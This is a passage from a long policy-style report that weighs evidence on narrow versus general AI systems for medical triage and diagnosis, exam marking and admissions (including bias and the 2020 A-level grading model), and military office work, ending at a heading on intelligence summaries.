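Specialisation has a better record with images, at least when the buyer uses a model as delivered. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma's developers report that it beat much larger general models on medical images. The most computationally demanding of those models needed 500 times as much computing to run as MedGemma's smallest version. A clinic with one modest computer might care more about that difference than about a few points of accuracy.

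*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the advantage lasts. The study, funded by public research money from Canada and Hong Kong, compared 18 models on 12 collections of X-rays, tissue slides, skin photographs and eye scans. For diagnosis, it measured how often a model gave a diseased image a higher score than a healthy one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

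Before any adaptation, the medical models scored about 4 percentage points higher than the related general models in diagnosis, which could be chance, and 7 points higher in answering questions about images, which probably was not. After the researchers adapted the general models to each task with labelled examples, they beat the unadapted medical models by 18 points in diagnosis and 9 in answering questions. On chest X-rays, the general models' average rose from 50.4% to 84.5%, though the best medical model still scored slightly higher.

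The comparison was uneven because the general models had been trained on labelled examples from the same collection as the test, including 223,414 chest X-rays. The researchers acknowledge this by describing the comparison as a choice between two ways of deploying a model. One set of retinal photographs had only 364 training images, and there the adapted general models' average lead over the best medical model shrank to 2 points, though the test had only 56 images, too few to support a conclusion. When both kinds of model were adapted in the same way and tested on unfamiliar types of image, the general models led by 5 or 6 points, but only the lead in answering questions was statistically significant. A buyer would also need to know how many cases a model would miss at a working threshold and whether it did worse for some groups of patients, neither of which Zhong and colleagues measured.

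### The quarrel over OpenEvidence

The most disputed comparison concerns OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of American physicians use it. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that general models did better. A reviewer of the first version accepted that the ranking might be right but found fundamental flaws in the design (*Nature Medicine*, *Peer Review File*, 2026). The researchers then added 100 questions from practising physicians, and the journal published the study in June 2026.

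*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in a medical journal, describes the study's final design, which compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and a rival tool, UpToDate Expert AI. A panel of three AI models marked the answers to 500 benchmark questions. Three of twelve physicians rated each answer to the 100 real questions without knowing which system had written it. The general models did better on all three measures. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, arguing that the general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had failed to get access to its system for an in-house product. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests as the journal requires.

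Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They showed 149 physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, again with the tools' names hidden. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly broke even, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers works for the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished the survey.

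In each study, the winner was the kind of system whose users had supplied the real questions. Vishwanath and colleagues took those questions from a hospital group's own version of ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues took them from OpenEvidence. Clinicians may well ask the two kinds of system different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician quoted by Spichak, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. Different questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because both studies also used questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, and still disagreed. On those questions, the difference may come from how the answers were marked. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' task, the models generally picked the same winner but ranked the rest differently, and GPT-5.5 notably preferred its own answers.

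A hospital could reasonably choose either kind of system on this evidence. Feng and colleagues asked which of two answers was more accurate, which doesn't show how often answers are wrong, because the more accurate answer could still be wrong. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees insufficient evidence that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

### Why a medical language model is not a narrow device

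MedGemma and OpenEvidence are specialised for medicine, but not for a single task as a narrow device is. A clinician can ask OpenEvidence about any drug, disease or patient, so a hospital has nearly as much to test as with any other general system. Leaving out subjects such as poetry and tax law hardly helps, because they posed little danger to patients.

*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* shows the difference on a small scale. The researchers trained a small classifier on a hospital's data to sort patients' online requests into the hospital's own administrative categories. It did this better than a general language model about 70 times its size, and better than HuatuoGPT-II, a medical language model. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the language models hadn't been trained on the hospital's data. But a narrow tool is meant to be trained for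 its specific task, and general medical knowledge, such as how the body processes metformin, doesn't help a model decide which desk should handle a repeat prescription.

Developers can also restrict a general model to one fixed task, as Relins and Birks did with police notes. For diagnosis, Zhong and colleagues left the general model unchanged, used it to turn each image into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier on those numbers. The resulting system can only give a score for the disease in question, so the general models that did so well in that part of the study were being used in a heavily restricted form.

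### Chatbots in patients' hands

Language models do much better on a written medical case alone than people do when they consult the same models about it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) showed this in an Oxford-led study of 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read an everyday scenario, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out, and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine.

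The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well on the action and better on the condition. Users left out symptoms, and the models gave a mix of good and bad suggestions that users could not tell apart. Two participants described much the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in slightly different words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

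The data company Prolific, the German foundation Dieter Schwarz Stiftung and government bodies in Britain and the United States supported the study. Its participants were acting out an illness and may have tried less hard than people who were really ill. The models date from 2024, and newer ones ask users more questions. But the researchers found that neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do, so a newer model's higher exam score does not show that the problem has gone.

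In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and had physicians decide how urgent each one was. They then gave ChatGPT Health 16 variations of each case, for instance changing the patient's race or sex, or adding a relative who played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

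The system did worst on the most and least urgent cases. It rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, but told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes or failing breathing to see a doctor within a day or two. It also sent about 65% of the patients who needed no urgent care to a higher level of care than necessary. In borderline cases, a relative's reassurance changed the advice, usually towards waiting. The patient's race and sex made no significant difference, though the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. Messages pointing to a suicide helpline appeared less reliably when the patient had named a method.

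OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people normally use the product, and some evidence supports this. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI*, repeated part of the test on five leading models, using 17 scenarios. In the original test, Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the system pick one of four letters and had prevented it from asking questions. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when the models received messages written as a patient would write them and could answer in their own words. For an asthma case, accuracy rose from 48% to 80%, and every model recognised the diabetic emergency each time.

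The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails its users, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Their result also gives reason to doubt that limiting a general model to a fixed set of answers makes it safe, because the restriction can itself create errors. A hospital therefore has to test the model in the restricted form it plans to use. Both triage tests also left out patients, who accounted for most of the problems in Bean and colleagues' study.

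### A general model behind the clinician

The results are better when a trained person supplies the facts. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor and often no specialist to ask. Penda and OpenAI built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o. It reads the electronic record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal, but the clinician makes every decision. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician may ignore, and red shows a warning that the clinician must view before continuing.

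*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of more than 5,000 records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimate that giving every Penda clinician the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

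This study is the best evidence so far for a general model in ordinary care, but it has two serious gaps. OpenAI and Penda ran it themselves, on their own product, and fewer documented errors did not clearly make patients healthier. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most primary-care patients recover whatever happens, so a study needs a great many of them to detect an effect on health. PATH, a global-health organisation, has since taken on a randomised trial of the tool to look for one.

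The gains also depended partly on Penda's work with its clinicians, who often ignored the warnings at first. Penda had to coach them and change when the warnings appeared. Another clinic that installed the same software without this effort might see little benefit. Clinicians can also follow bad advice, as experiments on over-reliance have shown. Penda's design gives some protection against this because clinicians write down a decision before seeing the model's feedback on it.

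### Two narrow systems with opposite records

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether a narrow system could take over part of this work. The software, Transpara, gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads mammograms with low scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also marks suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still decide which women to call back.

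More than 100,000 women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the usual two readers. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the first full results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. False alarm rates were almost equal, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do in the AI group.

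Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused illness. Missed cancers are a greater concern in screening, and they appear as "interval cancers" between one screening and the next. In the trial's main report in *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group after two years, compared with 1.76 in the control group. This is 12% fewer, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand that anything up to 20% more would count as no worse, so the system met that standard but was not shown to be better on this measure. It caught a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with no loss in specificity.

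Public and charitable bodies in Sweden, including the Swedish Cancer Society, funded the trial. It took place in one country with experienced radiologists, and nobody yet knows whether the approach it tested will reduce deaths. Still, it provided the evidence a buyer would want by comparing that approach with a demanding alternative. This was possible because the task stayed the same for years, everyone agreed on what a missed cancer was, and the researchers only had to wait for missed cancers to appear.

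The Epic sepsis model was just as narrow. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, built it to warn staff that a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported a score of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

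At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and raised an alarm on 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom staff had not already treated promptly. Epic disputed the findings, but the news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had since overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

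A further study at Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), helps to explain the gap. The model scored well across all its predictions, including those it made after staff had begun to act. On predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual first sign of suspicion, its score fell to 0.53. The model had apparently been relying on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.

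A general chatbot could fail in the same way, and the failure would be much harder to detect. The sepsis model left a number in every patient's record, and the hospital knew which patients had developed sepsis, so outsiders could count the model's errors without Epic's help. Even so, the count required a university with enough data and staff, and it came years after the model had gone into use. Until then, many hospitals that should have checked the model were reassured because its task was narrow and the supplier had reported a respectable figure.

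### Which decisions to give to which system

Reading screening mammograms is the clearest case for a narrow system. A trial compared an AI-supported process with reading by two radiologists, which is about as good as ordinary care gets, and found the AI-supported process at least as safe. A country with too few radiologists to read every mammogram twice has even more to gain, although it would need to confirm that the software works on its own machines and population.

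Alerts for sepsis and similar emergencies also suit a narrow system in principle. Given Michigan's experience, a hospital should first run the software on its own patients without showing staff the alerts, and count only those that come before staff have noticed the problem. If there are few of these, the hospital is better off without the software, because staff who get seven false alarms for every real one will stop checking the alerts.

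In primary care, the evidence supports using a general model to check a clinician's diagnosis and treatment choices after the clinician has made them. The evidence is strongest for clinics like Penda's, where a clinical officer would otherwise work alone. It is unclear how much the same tool would add in a hospital with a specialist nearby. The choice between a general and a medically trained model matters less than the dispute over OpenEvidence suggests, and a clinic can settle it by testing both on a few hundred of its own past cases. None of this evidence supports letting either kind of model diagnose or prescribe without a clinician.

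The case for patients triaging themselves with a chatbot is weak. People in Bean and colleagues' control group, who used the sources they already had, did no worse than those given a chatbot. Chatbots may compare better for people with no doctor within reach and no reliable source to search, but researchers have yet to test them with such people. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to go to hospital, the result is usually a wasted journey. Advice to stay at home failed in the most dangerous cases, so a service that offers a chatbot to the public should have a nurse or doctor confirm that advice whenever the symptoms could be serious.

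Dosing has the least evidence, since none of these trials measured whether a general model sets doses safely. Warner and colleagues tested models on medical calculations without a calculator, and the average score was 44%, though the leading models did better. When a dose follows from a formula, ordinary software can calculate it and give the same answer every time, so no language model is needed. When the dose depends on a conversation with the patient, as with adjusting insulin at home, a developer can restrict a language model to that one task, as the makers of the UpDoc insulin device have done. A hospital can then ask for a trial of the model on that task.

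## Judging a general system for marking, admissions and other educational decisions

A mark, a refused university place, a move to a lower class, a refusal of extra help for a learning difficulty or a finding of cheating stays on a student's record. Other people then act on that record for years without seeing the work behind it. A poor explanation from a chatbot tutor usually has no lasting effect, because the student can ask again or look in the textbook. But a tutoring program also makes consequential decisions once a school uses its scores to place students in classes.

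The harm from a wrong educational decision can take years to appear. A child placed in a lower maths class at eleven may discover at sixteen that she never covered the topics an advanced course requires, and nobody can say how she would have done in the higher class. Wrong marks are also harder for researchers to count than missed cancers, because no later event reveals them. A student who appeals has to prove that a judgement was wrong, which is hard when competent markers often disagree. She also can't tell from her own mark alone whether the system is harsh to people like her.

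### How closely models and people agree

Marking is the easiest of these decisions to study because researchers can give the same script to people and to a model. They usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. To calculate it, they add up the squared disagreements between two markers, divide the total by what chance would produce given each marker's usual mix of marks, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.745 between two human raters on a standard set of American school essays.

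Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies and found that agreement ranged from 0.00 (chance) to 0.97 (almost perfect). Because the range is so wide, a school cannot predict from published results how well a model will mark its own students' essays.

The best recent evidence comes from Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They gave three general models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked for students' degrees. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best instructions for each model and tested the models on the rest. The table shows the range across the three models.

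| University | Kappa | Same degree class as the human mark | Average error, in marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.48–0.61 | 55–62% | 5.0–6.3 |
| Nottingham | 0.35–0.41 | 48–57% | 5.1–5.9 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.28–0.33 | 34–37% | 8.3–8.6 |

All three models bunched their marks around 60. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them about 3 points apart. The average of the models' marks was nearly 12 points too high for work that people had marked below 50, and nearly 12 points too low for first-class work (70 or above). The models were therefore least accurate where a mark decides whether a student fails or gets a first.

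Manchester Metropolitan would have learned very little from a trial at Cambridge about how accurately the models would mark its own students' work. Differences in the mix of grades explained only 12% of the gap in average error between the two universities. The rest arose because the models marked work of the same class less accurately at Manchester Metropolitan. Corsi and colleagues cannot say whether the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking was responsible. Better instructions were not an easy fix. Giving Gemini the university's full marking criteria made it less accurate, and telling the models to stop bunching their marks improved none of them.

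These results are for models given no marked examples, which is how staff most often use them. A model trained on a university's own marked scripts might do better. The study had only one human mark for each assignment, so it relied on older research for how closely human markers agree. In one British study of psychology degrees, the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses. The models' correlations with human marks reached 0.67 at Cambridge, which is within that range, but were near or below the bottom of it at the other two universities.

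When the researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times, the marks barely changed, but the least consistent model still changed the degree class of about 13% of the assignments at least once. Other models have been much less consistent. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), repeated marks for the same university essay agreed only weakly, and agreement with human markers was close to zero. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on school-leaving essays and found that only one could grade them consistently.

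A model that marks consistently can still be wrong, and it will repeat its mistakes when a student asks for a re-mark. Another company's model may make the same mistakes. In Corsi and colleagues' study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

### Why average error is not enough

Suppose 400 students take an exam with a grade boundary at 60, and 100 of them belong to a minority group. The marks they deserve are spread evenly from 50 to 69, so 20 students deserve each mark, 5 of them from the minority. One marker randomly gives each script 2 points too many or 2 too few. The other marks the majority perfectly but takes 8 points off every minority student. Both markers have an average error of 2 points.

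| Expected result | Random marker | Marker harsh to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority students wrongly put below 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Minority students wrongly put below 60 | 5 | 40 |
| Majority students wrongly raised to 60 or more | 15 | 0 |
| Minority students wrongly raised to 60 or more | 5 | 0 |

Both markers put 40 students on the wrong side of the boundary, but the harsh marker denies the higher grade to 40 of the 50 minority students who earned it. Over ten exams, the random marker's errors mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 0.6 points in a student's average, while the harsh marker still leaves minority students' averages 8 points too low. Adding 2 points to everyone's mark would correct the harsh marker's overall average but leave minority students 6 points too low and everyone else 2 points too high.

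### First language and writing style

Models can treat groups differently even when they aren't told who wrote each assignment, because wording carries clues about the writer. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the assignments, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length. The models' combined marks were related to 20 of these features, while the human marks were related to 5, although this difference did not hold at every university.

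In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's general model Gemma 3 that had been fine-tuned on 480 marked essays to return only a score. The model scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, by writers with 11 different first languages. Human raters had sorted these essays into low, medium and high bands, and the model's score fell in the same band 78% of the time.

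The model's mistakes differed between language groups. It lowered 14% of German speakers' essays from high, the rating people had given them, to medium, but did the same to 48% of Japanese speakers' high-rated essays. It raised the ratings of 52% of low-rated essays by speakers of European languages and 34% of those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. A shortage of training examples does not explain this, since Chinese speakers had written more of the training essays than any other group.

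Gayed offers two explanations for the difference and cannot choose between them. The model may be reacting to features of a writer's first language that should not affect the score. Or the German speakers' essays may have been better than others in the same band, since a band covers several scores. The public data do not show where in the band an essay fell, so the original scores could help settle this. Restricting the model to one output did not remove the difference.

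Another design avoids the problem by changing an answer's style but not its content. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each one three ways: with grammar mistakes, in casual language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They then told two models to ignore style and grade the content out of 10. Casual wording lowered essay grades by 1.9 points with Llama 3.3 and 1.2 with Qwen 2.5, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9 respectively. Mathematics and programming grades hardly changed.

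This preprint used only 20 essays, all written by the researchers. Casual wording can also blur an argument, so they may not have kept the content of the essays quite constant. The contrast between subjects is still plausible and useful, because a model can check whether *x* equals 4 however the student words the answer. A school that wants to automate some marking has a better case for starting with answers of this kind.

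Evidence of bias in AI marking of American school essays is mixed. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to score about 5,600 essays and, in separate sessions, to guess whether each writer was a native speaker. When it guessed correctly, its scoring errors were about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers on a scale of 1 to 6, but the gap almost disappeared when it didn't. Recognising the writers may not have caused the larger errors, since the essays easiest to identify as non-native may also be the hardest to score. Differences by gender were minimal, and Yang and colleagues did not analyse race. They mention an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant difference by first language.

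### Dialect, and choosing between applicants

The best-known evidence on race concerns how models judge people, not schoolwork. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted an experiment in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a standard American English version that had the same meaning. They also compared unmatched tweets, which are closer to what people write in practice. They asked 12 versions of five language models, the newest being GPT-4, about the person who wrote each text, without mentioning race in the prompts.

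In one study, language models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs and a lower IQ. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the words were in that dialect and 62.1% when they were in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave only favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved such models' statements about race but had no clear effect on how they judged the dialect.

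Those models are now old, but researchers have since found similar bias in newer ones. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found significant bias in 117 of 120 combinations tested in a decision task, and larger models within a family generally showed more of it. The size of these effects is less certain. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models' judgements about housing and found that dialect changed scores only modestly more than a trivial difference between two people, such as liking red or blue.

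For admissions, the most relevant later test is by Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They had models rate the same matched tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, though not for every Llama model tested. Further training reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated texts singly, but less reliably when it compared them. An admissions office that uses a model to rank applicants against each other should therefore test it on rankings, because a test on single applications may understate the bias.

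None of these experiments measured marks or university offers, and a formal essay contains less dialect than a tweet. The experiments are more relevant to personal statements, interview transcripts and pupils' messages to a tutor. On selection, Jadhav and colleagues cite controlled comparisons in which the size and even the direction of a model's bias changed between versions. If several universities use the same version, the same error may affect an applicant at each of them.

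When few students cheat, a detection tool can flag more honest students than dishonest ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 essays are dishonest, and the tool catches 15 of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. If the school acted on every flag, it would accuse 35 students, about 20 of them innocent. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises awarding organisations on managing the risk of cheating with AI, so they have to look for it. But a flag like this is only a reason to talk to the student, and is far too weak to justify a penalty.

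### The A-level grades of 2020

A narrow system with published rules can also fail students on a national scale. A-levels are the exams that most English university applicants take at about 18. In summer 2020 the exams did not take place because of the pandemic, and exam boards used a statistical model to calculate grades under guidance developed with Ofqual, the exams regulator for England. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* describes what went into it. In outline, the main method worked like this:

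1. Schools sent in the grade they expected for each student in each subject, and ranked the students within each grade.
2. The model used the school's past results and the earlier attainment of its current students to set the spread of grades for that school and subject.
3. It gave out those grades in rank order, starting with the highest-ranked student.

The aim was to keep national results close to those of earlier years and make grades comparable between schools. But if a school's record implied one top grade in physics, the student ranked second could not get one, however good she was.

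Students received their grades on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the grades schools had proposed (Whittaker, 2020, *A-level results 2020*), even though the national share of top grades rose by 2.4 percentage points. National results could look reasonable even when many students' grades were wrong.

Accounts differ on which students lost most. Carr (2020), in *A-level results 2020*, reported that poorer pupils were more likely to have had their grades lowered, while Ofqual said it found "no evidence" of bias. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) explains part of the disagreement, showing that adjustments were larger for better-off students at the top two grades and for poorer students at lower grades. The design also disadvantaged schools that were improving quickly, because their students' grades depended partly on weaker results from earlier years.

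After a public outcry, the authorities changed the grading policy within four days. On 17 August, they decided to give each student the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that the grades set by schools rose most in schools with lower past results, probably because they had more room to rise.

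The model could produce this outcome without malfunctioning. It was designed to reproduce a plausible pattern of results, but students needed grades based on their own work, which the model never received. Critics could identify the fault because they knew the rules. In released emails (Schools Week, *John Dickens*, 2021), one correspondent complained that the model would penalise fast-improving schools and asked what would happen if it downgraded large numbers of results. The wording suggests that the writer saw the danger before results day. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) also documented the method and measures of its accuracy. If schools had asked a chatbot to predict the grades, critics would have had no such rules to examine. But the documentation did not stop the 2020 grades from going out, because it did not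 oblige anyone to correct the fault.

### What a school or exam board should require

Ofqual (2026), England's qualifications regulator, considers AI "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, though promising for quality assurance and for training markers. Using AI as the only marker breaks Ofqual's rules, which require human judgement. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, guidance from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, cites Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person". The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess or admit students as high-risk.

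A model can still serve as a second reader, but its tendency to bunch marks together limits this use. Suppose a school re-marks only scripts where the model's mark differs widely from the examiner's. If a tired examiner gives a first-class essay 62, a model that gives most essays about 60 will produce a similar mark, and the essay will not be re-marked.

An exam board should therefore start with blind double marking, in which two people mark the same sample of scripts without seeing each other's marks or the model's. The board then checks whether the model's marks differ from theirs more than theirs differ from each other. The sample should include many very good and very weak scripts, because Corsi and colleagues found the largest errors on those.

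The board also needs results for each group of students, which takes a large sample. At Manchester Metropolitan, the gaps between machine and human marks had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that spread, 200 students in each of two groups are enough to estimate a difference in treatment to within about 2 points. If one group has only 30 students, the uncertainty is nearly 4 points, enough to hide a serious bias. Most schools will have to rely on their exam board or pool their data. They should compare students who got the same mark from human markers, since otherwise the bunching alone could look like bias against a high-scoring group. Human markers may share the model's bias, so the board should also restyle some scripts, as Jadhav and colleagues did, and see whether the marks change.

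The board must keep the model version and instructions it tested unchanged until the last appeal is over. Gayed cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 agreed less with human raters on the later of two dates. A board can avoid unannounced changes by running a downloadable model such as Gemma on its own computers. If it rents a model, the contract should guarantee the same version for the whole exam season, and human markers should be ready to take over if the supplier withdraws it.

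Finally, students need an appeal they can use. The board should tell them that a model contributed to the mark, and have a person re-mark the script without seeing the earlier result. Students should not have to prove how the model went wrong. They must also get the answer before a university gives their place to someone else. England already has a priority review of marking, listed in Ofqual's 2026 guide for schools and colleges, which could include these appeals. An individual appeal cannot expose a bias that shows only across thousands of scripts. If group results reveal such a bias, the board should re-mark the work of every affected student, including those who did not appeal.

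## Judging a general system for military decisions

Armed forces use software for at least five jobs. The first is office work, which covers memos, travel forms, supply paperwork and reports. The second is intelligence analysis, which turns photographs, intercepted messages and news into summaries for commanders. The third is target nomination, in which an analyst or a program proposes an object or a person for attack. The fourth is operational planning, which means choosing forces, routes and timing. The fifth is crisis advice, which means recommending how a government should respond to another state, including whether to use force.

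A phone call can fix an error in a travel form, but choosing the wrong target may kill people within minutes. An error in one job can also affect another. If a summary leaves out an analyst's doubt about a vehicle, the next reader may propose that vehicle as a target. In Relins and Birks's policing example, a supervisor similarly acted on a summary that nobody had written for that purpose.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military systems by role because a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. The table follows this approach and adds what a tester could count.

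| Job | Types of system that can do it | What a tester can count |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | A general model with a chat interface | Errors and omissions in a sample of drafts |
| Intelligence summaries | Narrow programs for images, signals and faces; a general model to search and summarise | Missed and invented items, checked against the original material |
| Target nomination | A narrow detector of defined objects; a program that scores people; a general model that compiles reports on targets | Wrong and missed targets, if someone later establishes the truth |
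| Operational planning | Conventional software for routes and supplies; a general model that drafts and ranks options | Delays and shortages in exercises, but not whether a whole plan was "right" |
| Crisis advice | A general model | Almost nothing, since each crisis happens once |

Suppliers often combine several types of model in one product. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, made by the American software company Palantir, in which image-recognition models look for vehicles, other models read text, and the user asks questions in plain English. An officer who asks where the tanks are may therefore get a narrow detector's finding reworded by a language model. A tester has to check the detector and whether the rewording preserved the detector's uncertainty.

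### Office work on GenAI.mil

The best-documented military use of general models is GenAI.mil, a portal that has offered commercial models to the Pentagon's roughly three million personnel since December 2025. It opened with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Personnel may use all three with sensitive but unclassified information. The intended uses are mostly clerical. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration for ChatGPT, and market research and supply chains for Grok.

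The portal grew quickly, but its user figures don't show whether users' work improved. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported a million users after two months, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported 1.7 million by July. A senior official, James Mazol, gave the same total in September and said that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). He said about 80,000 had used it before the current administration, mostly on models the department had built itself. A day later, the headline of Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total, so officials must be counting in different ways.

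Most of the evidence about what users think of the system comes from people who would not be named. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports early praise for help with memos, slides and award paperwork, and worries about false output, bias and sensitive data. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The same official complained of being unable to build agents on the portal, although the Pentagon counts more than 100,000 agents there.

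A general model is the right kind of tool for most of this work. Nobody would pay for a separate narrow program for each type of memo, and a writer who knows the subject can correct the draft. The exceptions are documents whose readers can't check them. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one such use. A lawmaker who reads a false figure about a weapons programme may rely on it when voting. Approving a model for "planning" is also too broad, because the word could cover a training timetable or an attack. The distinction will matter more soon, since Mazol said the department would also put the leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

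### Intelligence summaries and targets

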